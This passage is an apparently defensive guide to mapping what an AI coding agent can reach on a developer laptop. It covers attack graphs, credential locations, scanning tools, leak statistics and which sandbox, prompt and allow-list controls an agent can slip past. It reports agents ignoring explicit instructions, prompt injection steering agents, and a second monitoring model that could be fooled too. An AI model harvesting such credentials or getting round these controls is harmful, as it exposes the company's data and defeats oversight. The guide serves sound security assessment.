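Few real systems follow exactly these four rules. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used an extended version of the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system, and concluded that the model can reveal real flaws with the proper extensions. For an agent on a laptop, the result is probably more useful as a guide to which arrows to draw than as a complete method.

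Information can also spread without any transfer of rights, as in Miller and Shapiro's example of Alice and Bob. Bishop tracks this spread with a second set of rules. For example, if a program can read a customer database and write to a wiki, the wiki's readers may be able to learn what is in the database, although nobody's permissions have changed.

### Attack graphs of company networks

An attack graph shows how someone who controls one machine or account could gain control of others. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes one built for a real organisation from 8.5 days of sign-in records from March 2007 and data on groups and administrator rights. The graph had 351,919 nodes (197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups) and about 4.5 million arrows between them.

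There were four types of arrow. One led from a machine to each account that had signed in there, because the machine stores a ticket that lets it act for that user. Another led from an account to each group it belonged to. The other two types led from accounts and from groups to the machines they administered. An attacker who took over one machine could use the accounts signed in there to take over more machines, then use the accounts on those. Dunagan and colleagues call this an identity snowball attack.

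In a random sample of 1,000 machines where somebody had signed in, 981 gave an attacker a route to more than 1,000 other machines. A program called Heat-ray then proposed changes to the network's settings, such as removing administrator rights from very large groups or stopping powerful accounts from signing in to ordinary machines. After ten rounds of proposals and less than three hours of work, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines gave an attacker that much reach. This figure comes from recalculating the graph of routes between machines with the accepted changes, not from attacking the network afterwards.

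Simpler rules did much worse. When the researchers removed administrator rights from 167 groups that combined many members with many machines, 503 of the 1,000 starting machines could still reach more than 1,000 others. When they instead restricted accounts to signing in on a single machine, 776 could. Combining the two rules still left 240. The researchers applied these rules to each group or account separately, whereas Heat-ray took into account how each change would affect paths across the whole network. An assessor who reviews an agent's permissions one at a time also misses their effect on those paths.

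The study covers one organisation, and its main calculation assumes the worst case, in which people keep signing in to the same machines. The researchers also tested a case in which every ticket disappeared immediately after sign-in. From half of the 100 machines sampled for this test, an attacker could still reach more than 700 others within a day. But the researchers treated administrator rights over a machine as enough to take it over, and tried only some of the techniques for doing so.

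BloodHound, a widely used security tool, applies the same idea to the accounts, groups and machines of company networks. Its maker, SpecterOps (2025), advises customers to study the causes of attack paths as well as close them, and says this work almost always focuses on restricting access to the most privileged identities. Dunagan and colleagues argue that protecting a few valuable machines is not enough, because losing a large number of ordinary desktops is also unacceptable. Both approaches can use the same graph. The owner of a customer database would follow the arrows backwards to find everyone who can reach it, while the assessor of an agent would follow them forwards from the laptop.

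An attacker has to break into a machine before using its accounts, but an agent that an employee starts is already on it. However, Heat-ray's four types of arrow would miss the example laptop's path through a repository, a pipeline and a key in a configuration file. An attack graph built for sign-ins needs more types of arrow to represent what an agent can reach.

### Graph models for agents

Several papers from 2026 adapt these graphs to agents. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions while it works. A language model first turns the user's task into a structured record of what the agent should do, which data need protection and which steps must come first. Ordinary code then turns the record into a graph of how data could move. Before any action with an outside effect, a solver (a program that checks logical constraints) looks for a forbidden path. For example,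 a rule might forbid data labeled "secret" from reaching an action that sends something over the network. If the solver finds a forbidden path, a gateway blocks the action.

The solver's answer is reliable only for the graph it receives. Zhang and colleagues assume that every relevant action passes through the gateway, that the tools do nothing beyond what the gateway allows, and that someone has translated the rules correctly. If the language model misses a sensitive file, the graph will not contain it. Their prototype also treats a terminal command as a single step and does not track what happens inside it. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which do much of their work in the terminal.

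Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 benchmark cases, and it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It stopped 98.9% of the actions it should have stopped but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. The second figure overstates how well FAVA did when it had to work mainly from written tasks and instructions. On the two benchmarks that required this, it allowed 3 of 72 harmless cases. On the other two it allowed all 91, but the benchmarks had supplied evidence about the agent's actions in most of those cases. A program that blocked everything would have matched FAVA's accuracy of 84.4% on one of the first two benchmarks and scored 92.6% on the other, where FAVA scored 90.8%. The tests used simulated services and local systems, so they do not show how FAVA would perform in a company.

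A graph of what an agent can reach does not show who can influence it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs. The authority graph records who passed authority to whom, from the user and the company to the agent and the services it uses. The information-flow graph records where content came from and where it can go. When an agent tries to use a tool, the system should check that the agent has the authority to use it and that the content that prompted the request is allowed to trigger that action.

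The wiki on the example laptop would appear in both graphs. In the authority graph, it is a resource that the agent can open with the developer's session. In the information-flow graph, it is a source of text written by other employees, which the agent may follow. The count of 59 comes from the authority graph alone. Surapani and colleagues based their proposal on a review of 89 sources and did not test it in a deployment.

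*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a permission graph with the user's request, the agent's memory and its earlier actions. The same command to delete a file may be part of a cleanup the user requested or the result of an attacker's text. To tell the difference, a system would have to know which text led the agent to act. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would supply this information, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. They also warn that individually safe actions can break the rules in combination.

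Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, studies such combinations across several agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way, because an agent that hands over a task also reads the reply. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others, so calculating it is the same as calculating reach with agents as the nodes.

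Parisel also measures how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to a division at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between an action in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If the two actions share only the company as a whole, the distance is 0.875. This distance, which Parisel calls a "compositional blast radius", does not measure harm. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource.

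The graph includes an arrow between two agents only if the distance between some of their actions reaches a threshold that the company chooses. This keeps the graph manageable but can leave out a path. Suppose the first agent writes only finance reports, the second reads them and writes build files for engineering, and the third reads only those build files. With the threshold of about 0.22 in Parisel's example, neither handover would produce an arrow, because each stays within one department and scores at most about 0.05, so the graph would show no path from the first agent to the third. The second agent would also stay under Parisel's separate limit of 0.5 on the spread of a single agent's actions, since its spread is about 0.22. The ordinary reach calculation would find the path because it has no threshold.

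For 100 agents with 50 actions each, the calculation needs at most about 25 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. But a company would first have to describe its resources, how sensitive they are, what each approval unlocks, and which agents may influence each other. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company and does not establish how accurate its warnings would be in a real one.

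### OpenAI's three measures

A manager cannot tell from a long list of reachable resources how bad the outcome could be. OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make another decision.

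OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records, but it needs independent approval before sending a reply. OpenAI points out that this approval does not undo the fact that the agent has read a record, or prevent it from disclosing the record by another permitted route. If the agent can also open web pages, it could put a customer's details into the address of a page it requests, which would send them to whoever runs the site.

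| Measure | With web access | If the company blocks web access |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Customer records, draft replies and outside websites | The same, if the assessor counts it before controls |
| Effective blast radius | Disclosure through a website, or harm from a bad reply that someone approves | Harm from a bad reply that someone approves |
| Maximum completed effect | Customer details reach an outsider | A bad draft waits for approval |

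In both cases, the blast radius includes harm from a bad reply, because the person who approves replies can make mistakes. The maximum completed effect covers only what the agent can do before that person decides, so it leaves this harm out. An assessor who reported only the maximum completed effect might make the second version of the agent look harmless.

The reachable surface corresponds closely to the reach, although OpenAI gives no method for calculating it and does not say how many further steps to include. The blast radius depends on the remaining reach, which is what is left after the company applies enforced limits. The maximum completed effect needs some care because an agent can do a lot of damage through many small actions, none very serious by itself. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

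On the example laptop, the pipeline deploys changes without approval, so the agent could change a live service and copy the customer database before anyone else had to make a decision.

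## How to list what an agent inherits on a machine

The reach calculation starts from the resources an agent can use directly, so an assessor must find these first. Because the employee may not remember them all, the assessor searches the machine layer by layer, from the agent's process out to the network. She then queries each service to see what the credentials she found allow.

The assessor needs the company's written permission, because the search looks a lot like the start of a break-in. *Dev Machine Guard Now Inventories Where Developer Credentials Live* (Ray, 2026) describes malware whose target list was the standard places where developer tools keep credentials. The assessor starts with much the same list. The permission should name the machines and accounts she may examine and the services she may query. It should also cover the employee's private material, because the browser on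 a company laptop may be signed in to a personal bank account.

For each credential, the assessor records its location, its type, the service and account it belongs to, what it permits, when it expires, and any decision to let the agent use it. She never records the value itself, because a report containing working keys would be another place to steal them from, and an agent on her own laptop might read it. She should also leave out fragments of the value and hashes (short codes computed from it), because an attacker can test guesses at a weak password against its hash. StepSecurity's scanning tool, Dev Machine Guard, keeps neither fragments nor hashes.

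Without hashes, duplicate secrets are harder to spot, and there may be many of them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that malware had collected from thousands of machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. The assessor can compare copies on the laptop itself and note in her report which entries are duplicates.

### The agent's process and the application that launched it

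The assessor first identifies the account the agent runs under and lists its groups and privileges. On macOS and Linux the command `id` lists an account's groups, and on Windows `whoami /all` lists its privileges as well. Groups can give an ordinary-looking account administrator power, which is easy to overlook. On Linux, for example, an account whose groups let it control Docker, a program that runs software in containers, can usually start a container with access to the machine's whole disk and so act as an administrator. The assessor should also note whether the account can run administrator commands without a password.

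An agent can also inherit rights from the application that launched it. macOS blocks applications from some folders, including the one that holds Apple Mail's messages, unless the user allows access. If an employee has given the terminal Full Disk Access, the programs it starts generally have it too. An agent might therefore be able to read the mail folder when the employee starts it in the terminal, but not when she starts it in a code editor. On Windows, a terminal opened as administrator passes its elevated rights to the agent. Because the account name is the same in every case, the assessor records the launching application and its permissions for each way the employee starts the agent.

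Scanners are subject to the same rules. Ray advises companies to give Dev Machine Guard Full Disk Access on macOS, because it checks several locations in protected folders. A scanner with fewer rights than the terminal could miss credentials that the agent can read.

### Files and environment variables

Many credentials are in ordinary files. The checklist in GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* includes `.env` files, which hold project settings and often passwords, as well as cloud credentials, package manager tokens, and old notes and scripts. Notes and scripts are the easiest to miss because people put them anywhere, and a scanner that checks only standard locations will not open them.

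Making a credential file readable only by its owner is a common precaution, but an agent that runs as the owner can still read it. Netwrix's *AIHound*, a scanner for the credentials of AI tools, rates an unencrypted secret as critical if every account on the machine can read it, and one level lower if only the owner can, a difference that does not affect what such an agent can read. Windows laptops that also run Linux programs, through a Microsoft feature called WSL, need to be searched from both Windows and Linux. According to Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), credential files on the Windows side can appear to Linux programs as open to every account, whatever protection Windows gives them.

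The assessor makes a separate list of files the agent can write to, because even a file without secrets can extend the agent's reach. A shell startup file runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and a build file may run later in a pipeline that has more powerful credentials than the laptop. A search for passwords would miss both. In the reach graph, each of these files needs an arrow to whatever it can cause to happen.

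Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to the programs it starts. Tools often use them for passwords and keys. The assessor records the names of these variables and the services they belong to. An agent's variables can depend on how it was started, since a terminal reads the employee's startup files but an editor opened from the desktop may not. The agent's own settings can add more. Kramer (2026) notes in *Blacklight* that Claude Code's settings file can define variables that contain API keys or cloud credentials.

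An environment variable can also override a saved sign-in. Netwrix explains that Claude Code uses an API key in its environment before the sign-in on disk, so the credential file may show one account while the agent uses another. The only sure way to see the variables is to list them from the agent's process. The usual command also prints their values, and if the agent runs it, the harness sends those values to the model, so the assessor needs a command that prints only the names.

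### Credential stores, helpers and signed-in sessions

A credential store, such as Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows, keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to programs on request. The same agent may use a store on one system and a plain file on another. Netwrix found that Claude Code keeps its sign-in credentials in Keychain on macOS but in an unencrypted file on Linux and Windows. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, uses the system's store where it can, but falls back to a plain file on Linux machines without one.

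An agent can still obtain an encrypted credential, because the store has to release it to someone. According to Netwrix, the code editor VS Code encrypts its extensions' secrets with a key that any process running as the same user can obtain. This protects the secrets if the disk is stolen, but does little against a program the employee has started. The assessor should record which stores are unlocked while the agent runs, which services their credentials are for, and whether they prompt the employee before releasing anything. Listing the entries by name is enough for this.

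Helper programs are harder to notice. They supply saved tokens to other programs, so the agent can use a token without reading it. Some hold a developer's SSH keys, which open connections to other machines, and sign requests without revealing the keys. If the token on the example laptop were in Keychain, a search of the files would not find it, but the agent could still upload to all 40 repositories. The assessor therefore looks for the helper's settings, which show the services it supplies credentials for.

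Cloud tools usually save a session after the employee signs in, often with several profiles for different accounts. The tools for Kubernetes, which runs a company's programs across a cluster of machines, save a similar list of clusters and accounts. Only one entry is active at a time, but an agent can select another with a single command-line option, so the assessor lists them all. An expired token in the inventory may belong to a session that is still usable. Netwrix reports that Claude Code's access tokens expire after about an hour, but a longer-lived refresh token in the same file can obtain new ones.

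Signed-in browser sessions matter most when the agent has a tool that controls a browser. If that browser uses the employee's normal profile, the agent can open the mailbox and the wiki as the employee, without a password or a token. The assessor records which profile the tool uses and which company services that profile is signed in to. If the tool starts a fresh profile, the employee's sessions may still be on disk, where an agent with file access might be able to copy them.

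### The agent's settings, saved sessions, skills and connections

An agent's own folders contain a record of much of what it can do. Kramer catalogues these folders for Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI. The settings in them show which projects the employee has marked as trusted, which commands run without approval, how the sandbox is set up and which MCP servers the agent can use. Settings may come from several files in the employee's home folder and in the project, so the assessor has to record where each one comes from and which version of the agent reads it.

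Kramer found that saved sessions can contain internal addresses, deployment procedures and commands with credentials in them. People rarely treat these sessions as credential stores because they look like history. A password that a developer pasted into a prompt in March may still be there in December, readable by every later session. The assessor records where the sessions are, how far back they go and what kinds of secrets they hold, without copying the conversations.

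A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The scripts run with the agent's access. For each skill, the assessor records its source, its version and any tools the skill approves in advance. If a skill's author left a key in the code, the skill can also bring in an outsider's credential that nobody at the company decided to use.

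With MCP, one file often holds the credentials for several services. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the credentials that MCP servers receive at startup often come from the configuration file of the application that launches them. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab all worked this way in April 2025.

An assessor can easily read the wrong configuration file. Netwrix found that on Windows, the button for editing Claude Desktop's configuration may open a different file from the one the application reads. A copy of the configuration may also exist outside the machine. For example, VS Code can synchronise the MCP settings of Cline, a coding extension, and any credentials in them to the employee's cloud account.

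The configuration gives the command that starts a server, but usually not what the server can do. Finding out requires running the server's code and asking it for its list of tools. Snyk's *Agent Scan* does this after asking for consent, and Snyk advises users to scan untrusted configurations inside a sandbox. An assessor should read the command before agreeing to run it.

### Local services and network position

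Some access needs no credential, so a search for secrets cannot find it. A developer's test database may accept connections from any program on the same machine, and an internal website may accept anyone on the company network. The agent has the same network access as the laptop it runs on. If the employee connects to the company's private network, the agent can use that connection for as long as it stays open.

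For each service the agent can contact, the assessor records its address, whether it requires a sign-in, and whether the laptop must be on the company network to reach it. She should test from the agent's own process, since a sandbox may block connections that the employee can make. On a cloud machine, she also checks for the provider's metadata service, an address from which programs can often obtain credentials for the machine's own account. Contacting every address on a network can trigger alarms or disrupt old equipment, so she needs permission for the addresses she plans to try.

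### Asking the issuing service

A search of the example laptop finds five credentials: a token, a cloud sign-in, a database password and two browser sessions. To identify the 55 resources, the assessor has to query the services that issued the credentials to find out what each one permits.

| Credential | Question for the service | What the answer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting token | Which repositories can it read, change or delete? | Pipelines that a change would start |
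| Cloud sign-in | Which roles does the account hold, and over which buckets? | Other roles it can switch to |
| Database password | Which tables can this user read or change? | Other accounts with the same password |
| Mailbox session | Which mailboxes can this person open or send from? | Services that send password resets there |
| Wiki session | Which pages can this person read or edit? | Credentials that people have pasted into pages |

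The assessor first identifies the account that the credential belongs to, because a file name like `test-key` is not reliable evidence. Amazon's cloud has a command that returns the identity behind the current credentials. She then finds out what the account may do, preferably by asking the service's administrator. Kubernetes has a command that lists the current account's permissions, but on some services a credential may not be allowed to list its own, and using it leaves log entries that someone could later mistake for the agent's work. She should not test whether a token can delete a database by trying to delete one.

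A scanner can do part of this work. Pringled's *agentcheck*, by Thomas van Dongen, checks whether the active Amazon credentials carry administrator-level policies, whether the Google Cloud account is an owner or editor, and whether the Azure account is an owner or contributor. These checks find only the broadest roles. On the example laptop, an account with none of them could still read all 12 storage buckets, so the assessor also needs the full list of permissions.

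Old credentials often still work. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. But GitGuardian also reports that 46% of the critical secrets in its data have no automatic validity check. Many are private keys or passwords for custom systems, which don't show which service accepts them. The assessor should mark these secrets as unknown and ask their owners about them. Similarly, agentcheck reports a check that times out as uncertain and never fails a build because of it. A company may want that in a build pipeline, but in an assessment, the assessor should follow up on uncertain results.

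### Document permissions for Microsoft 365 Copilot

A scan of the laptop reveals little about a vendor-hosted assistant, because the documents the assistant can open are on the vendor's servers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, is a common example. According to Microsoft's documentation, it shows employees only the company data they already have permission to view. An assessor can therefore replace most of the machine scan with reports on document permissions.

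Microsoft 365 keeps most shared documents in SharePoint. SharePoint administrators can run reports on sites with content open to the whole company or shared through company-wide links. The assessor chooses an employee and lists the employee's groups, the sites and files those groups can open, and everything open to everyone. As on a laptop, she then looks for the decision behind each entry. A salary spreadsheet may have been open to the whole company for years without causing trouble because nobody knew where it was. Copilot could find it when an employee asks an innocent question about pay.

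A permissions report organized by site can miss a single file with its own permissions. A count of company-wide links can overstate access, since a link is of little use to an employee who has never received it. The assessor also needs separate lists of the employee's mail, chats and connected outside services, and of the actions Copilot can take, since a report on viewing rights does not cover those actions. The assessor can test the result by signing in with a test account that belongs to the same groups as the employee and asking Copilot about a few sensitive subjects.

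### What each method misses

An assessor can read the configuration, run checks from inside the agent's process, or study logs of what the agent has done. Each method misses something that another can find.

Configuration is the easiest to collect across many machines, but its meaning depends on the agent that reads it. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving `find`, a command that searches for files and can also run other programs. The researchers' scanner treated a rule that approved every use of `find` as permission to run anything, but according to Claude Code's documentation, such rules don't cover the command's dangerous forms. The researchers had written a second program to check the scanner, but it contained the same mistake and so didn't catch it. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

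The meaning of a setting can also change between versions. Kapner and colleagues note that before version 2.1.257, a project's own settings could turn off Claude Code's approval prompts. Configuration also can't show whether a suspicious combination leads to harm. An experimental rule in their scanner for detecting credentials that could flow out to the network flagged six repositories. Five used a key with the service that issued it, and the sixth contained code for counting tokens, the units of text that models process.

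The best way to see what an agent can access at a given moment is to have it run a short script through its terminal tool. The script then runs with the agent's account, variables, sandbox and network connection. Asking the model what it can access can't replace this check, because its answer can draw only on its prompt and what it has already looked at. The script can still miss MCP servers, which run as separate processes with their own credentials and sometimes outside the sandbox. It also misses anything unavailable at the time, such as a locked password store. Van Dongen suggests running agentcheck in the same terminal just before the agent starts. This captures the terminal's variables, but not the agent's own settings or its sandbox.

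Logs can reveal access that the inventory missed. If the cloud provider's log shows the agent's machine opening a storage bucket that isn't in the inventory, the assessor has overlooked a credential. But logs show only the access that was used. If the agent on the example laptop fixed the bug without trouble, its log would contain 1 repository and none of the other 54 resources.

Logs of file access may also fail to show which files an agent read. Kramer warns that on Windows, a record that a file changed does not prove that a program read it. To record reads, an administrator has to turn on auditing and choose the files to watch. The standard file events on macOS also report changes rather than reads, and recording reads on Linux can produce an unmanageable volume of data. Logs of the agent's tool calls help, but they may contain only the command `pytest`, for example, and not the files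 that the tests opened.

Some products add their own ways to observe an agent. GitGuardian's *Core concepts* describes hooks that scan an agent's prompts and tool calls for secrets, and a decoy Amazon credential that the company plants where thieves look first. The decoy gives access to nothing, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. If an agent tried to use it, that would show the agent was picking up credentials on its own initiative or on an attacker's instructions, but the absence of an alarm gives no information about the real credentials stored beside the decoy.

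### Four scanning tools

Four scanners from 2026 automate parts of the search. Security vendors make three of them, and the fourth, agentcheck, is van Dongen's own project.

| Tool and maker | What it covers | What it leaves to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| agentcheck, Thomas van Dongen | Active cloud accounts and their broadest roles, Kubernetes, more than 100 environment variables and credential files, Docker, SSH keys | Inactive profiles, browser sessions, saved agent sessions |
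| AIHound, Netwrix | Credentials of 29 AI tools, including those for MCP servers, with file permissions and expiry dates | What each credential permits |
| Blacklight, SpecterOps | Settings, approval rules, sign-in files and saved sessions of four agents | Credentials outside the agents' folders |
| Dev Machine Guard, StepSecurity | 13 kinds of developer credentials, plus agents, MCP configurations, editor extensions and packages | Keychains, credential helpers, environment variables, browser stores, password managers, and whether a credential still works |

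The makers' pages describe what the tools look for but do not report how accurate they are. Measuring accuracy would require running each tool on machines with known contents and counting missed credentials and false positives. Kramer concedes that Blacklight's patterns for finding secrets in saved sessions may produce many false positives. An assessor can therefore use a finding as a lead, but cannot treat an empty result as evidence that a machine is clean.

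Dev Machine Guard gives a security team an overview of a whole company, showing how many machines hold each kind of credential and how many store it unencrypted. Ray explains that most developer tools store credentials unencrypted because they have to sign in without asking anyone, so a high count does not mean that employees have been careless. *Dev Machine Guard Is Now Open Source* (Kurmi, 2026) described the tool in March as an inventory of agents, extensions and packages, and StepSecurity added credentials in August. Blacklight examines a few agents much more closely. SpecterOps built it for authorised attackers as well as defenders, and its quietest version checks only file names, sizes and dates.

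AIHound can export its findings to BloodHound, which draws them as attack paths, so it is the closest of the four to the reach calculation. Its coverage has grown quickly, from the more than 14 AI tools mentioned in Netwrix's *Introducing AIHound* to the 29 listed on the package page, so the assessor should record which version she used. She also has to clean its output, because AIHound hides only the middle of each secret. It can also run as an MCP server, so that an agent can scan the machine it works on. The findings then go to the model, which an assessor may not want.

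All four tools could miss the database password on the example laptop, because it is in another project's file and none of the tools' makers describes searching every project on the machine. A general secret scanner, which examines the contents of any folder, would be more likely to find it.

### How common the exposures are

Published measurements can help an assessor decide where to look first, though none of them measures what agents inherit on a typical company laptop.

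Kapner and colleagues studied the configuration that developers publish along with their code. They found 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, and kept 3,171 with enough agent components to study. Of these, 2,660 were complete agent setups and the others were collections of skills. In 409 of the setups (15.4%), they found at least one of three exposures:

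| Exposure | Setups | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | The next start may run code that nobody has reviewed |
| A skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) | The agent may run commands without asking |
| A setting that approves broad command execution | 67 (2.5%) | The agent may run commands without asking |

Only 1,063 of the setups used MCP, and 24.5% of those had an unfixed version. An assessor who finds an MCP configuration should therefore check its version numbers early.

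These are counts of what the files declare. The researchers did not run the agents, so they cannot tell how often a declaration took effect. They also did not measure how many exposures the scanner missed. One of them reviewed the classifications by hand and agreed with 93.3% of them, but with only 70.7% of the 157 disputed cases that a language model had resolved. The sample also over-represents projects that advertise their use of agents, and private company repositories may differ.

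Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, ran the skills they suspected. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on one marketplace and used keywords and code analysis to pick out 3,156 that might mishandle credentials. They ran each one in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious, for a total of 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample.

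Printing credentials or other sensitive values caused 1,007 (73.5%) of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills. A developer might print a token while testing an ordinary program and do little harm. When an agent runs the same code, the harness passes the output to the model, and the token may also end up in a saved session. Recognising the leak in 76.3% of the leaking skills required reading the written instructions and the code together, so an assessor who reviews only the scripts would probably miss many leaks.

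The true share of leaking skills in the sample may be higher because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could lose track of a credential once the program copied it to another variable. The figure also gives every skill equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so it does not show how likely an installed skill is to leak.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, repeats the widely circulated figure that 88% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers require credentials. The figure comes from Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, written for the security company Astrix. The researchers downloaded the README file, the introductory page, of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% were not real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. Skverer also warns that the model's answers on whether a server needs credentials at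 all are probably inaccurate, but Ganesan omits this warning.

The same analysis found that 53% of servers used long-lived keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. The model could not identify the type for another 26.4%, so the share using long-lived keys or tokens could be considerably higher than 53%. A README shows only what a server asks for, so an assessor still has to find out what the employee supplied.

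The other count comes from GitGuardian, which found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian tested them. Some of the other 21,891 may also work, since many kinds of secrets have no automatic test. GitGuardian does not report how many configuration files contained no secrets, so the count cannot show how often MCP users expose secrets this way. It also leaves out files that stayed on a laptop or in a private repository. In GitGuardian's wider monitoring, 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

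The closest thing to a census of secrets on developer machines is the data collected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages in late 2025 and gathered secrets wherever someone installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Its website reports that 3,074 machines (44%) held more than 10 secrets, but the text of its full report gives the share as about 30%. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, thinks the figures are low because the malware did not search the agents' own folders.

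The machines are not a fair sample of company laptops, because 59% were build servers rather than personal computers and all of them had installed an infected package. The example laptop, with five credentials, would be among the 3,869 machines that held ten or fewer.

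## Which limits are enforced and which are only stated

Without any limits, the agent on the example laptop can reach 59 resources. An assessor has to work out which of the company's limits reduce that number. Only enforced limits do, such as a sandbox or a rule on a server, because they hold whatever the model decides. A stated limit is just an instruction or policy that people expect the agent to follow.

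An assessor can tell an enforced limit from a stated one by supposing that the model has already chosen the forbidden action, through a mistake or a prompt injection, and asking what would stop it. If the only control is an instruction to stay out of production, nothing would block the action, so the limit is only stated.

Many controls block less than the company intended. A rule that blocks a certain delete command is enforced only for that command, even if the company wanted to prevent any loss of files. The assessor should therefore describe each limit by the effect the company wants to prevent, then check whether the control tests for that effect.

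| Control | What it checks | Enforced? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing | No | Everything the agent could do without it |
| Permission prompt | Whether someone approved the action | Until someone approves | Whatever the approved command does |
| Command allow-list | The text of a command | For the text, not the effect | Unexpected effects of permitted commands |
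| File and network sandbox | Each file and address a command uses | Yes | Tools outside the sandbox, and services it permits |
| Container or virtual machine | Access to anything outside it | Yes | Whatever is inside, and services it can contact |
| Rule at the affected service | Each request to that service | Yes | Other services, and whatever the rule permits |

Research has concentrated on limits that are only stated, which are weaker than enforced ones. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on agents' authority as an unsolved problem.

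### Instructions, prompts and command lists

A model usually follows a written instruction, but not always. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of those reports the model ignored the instruction, and in 28, with some overlap, the harness had shortened a long session and the instruction was no longer in the prompt. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it would still fail to follow those missing from the prompt.

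Some companies add a second model to monitor the first. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, object that someone who can trick one agent into a malicious action might be able to trick two. Instructions and monitoring models probably prevent some mistakes, and they cost little. The assessor should list them in her report, but she should not lower her estimate of what the agent can reach because of them.

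A permission prompt is a stronger control because the harness will not run the command until someone answers, but an approved command still has the developer's full access. The prompt shows the command but not what it will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, and Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which an approval prompt gave the user too little information. People tend to turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts, and it was a factor in 80 reports, including some of those 31.

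According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to an MCP tool if the tool is labelled as destructive. The MCP server's author writes that label, so an assessor who relies on the approval prompt is trusting the author to label the tool correctly.

Command allow-lists and block-lists compare the text of a command with a set of patterns. Among the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Cursor had no default rules and Claude Code had about 150. These lists are unreliable because different commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects in different projects. This mismatch between text and effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. In 77 reports, including some of those 52, the harness had rules for its own file tools that did not apply to terminal commands.

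### Sandboxes for files and network traffic

A sandbox works at a lower level, so its restrictions apply however the model phrases a command. The operating system attaches them to a process, and every program that process starts inherits them. When one of these programs opens a file, the system checks the sandbox's restrictions as well as the account's permissions. In Anthropic's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each destination with a list of permitted domains.

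How much a sandbox limits an agent depends on its settings. Codex's sandbox is on by default, blocks network access, and allows writing only to the project and temporary folders. Claude Code's is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the project and a few other folders, and they need approval to contact a new domain. They can still read most of the computer. This includes credential files unless the user or company specifies which credentials to block, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list.

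Claude Code's sandbox also covers only terminal commands. The agent's own file tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the employee's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. On the example laptop, this kind of sandbox could stop terminal commands from reaching the wiki while an MCP server could still open it.

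The meaning of the word "sandbox" needs checking. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, OpenCode, has no operating-system sandbox. In its code, "sandbox" means a separate working copy of the project.

A sandbox can also be too restrictive to work in. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites and builds, after which the harness offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. These repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off altogether. An assessor should therefore ask developers which ordinary tasks fail inside the sandbox, because they will have made exceptions for those tasks.

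### Containers and virtual machines

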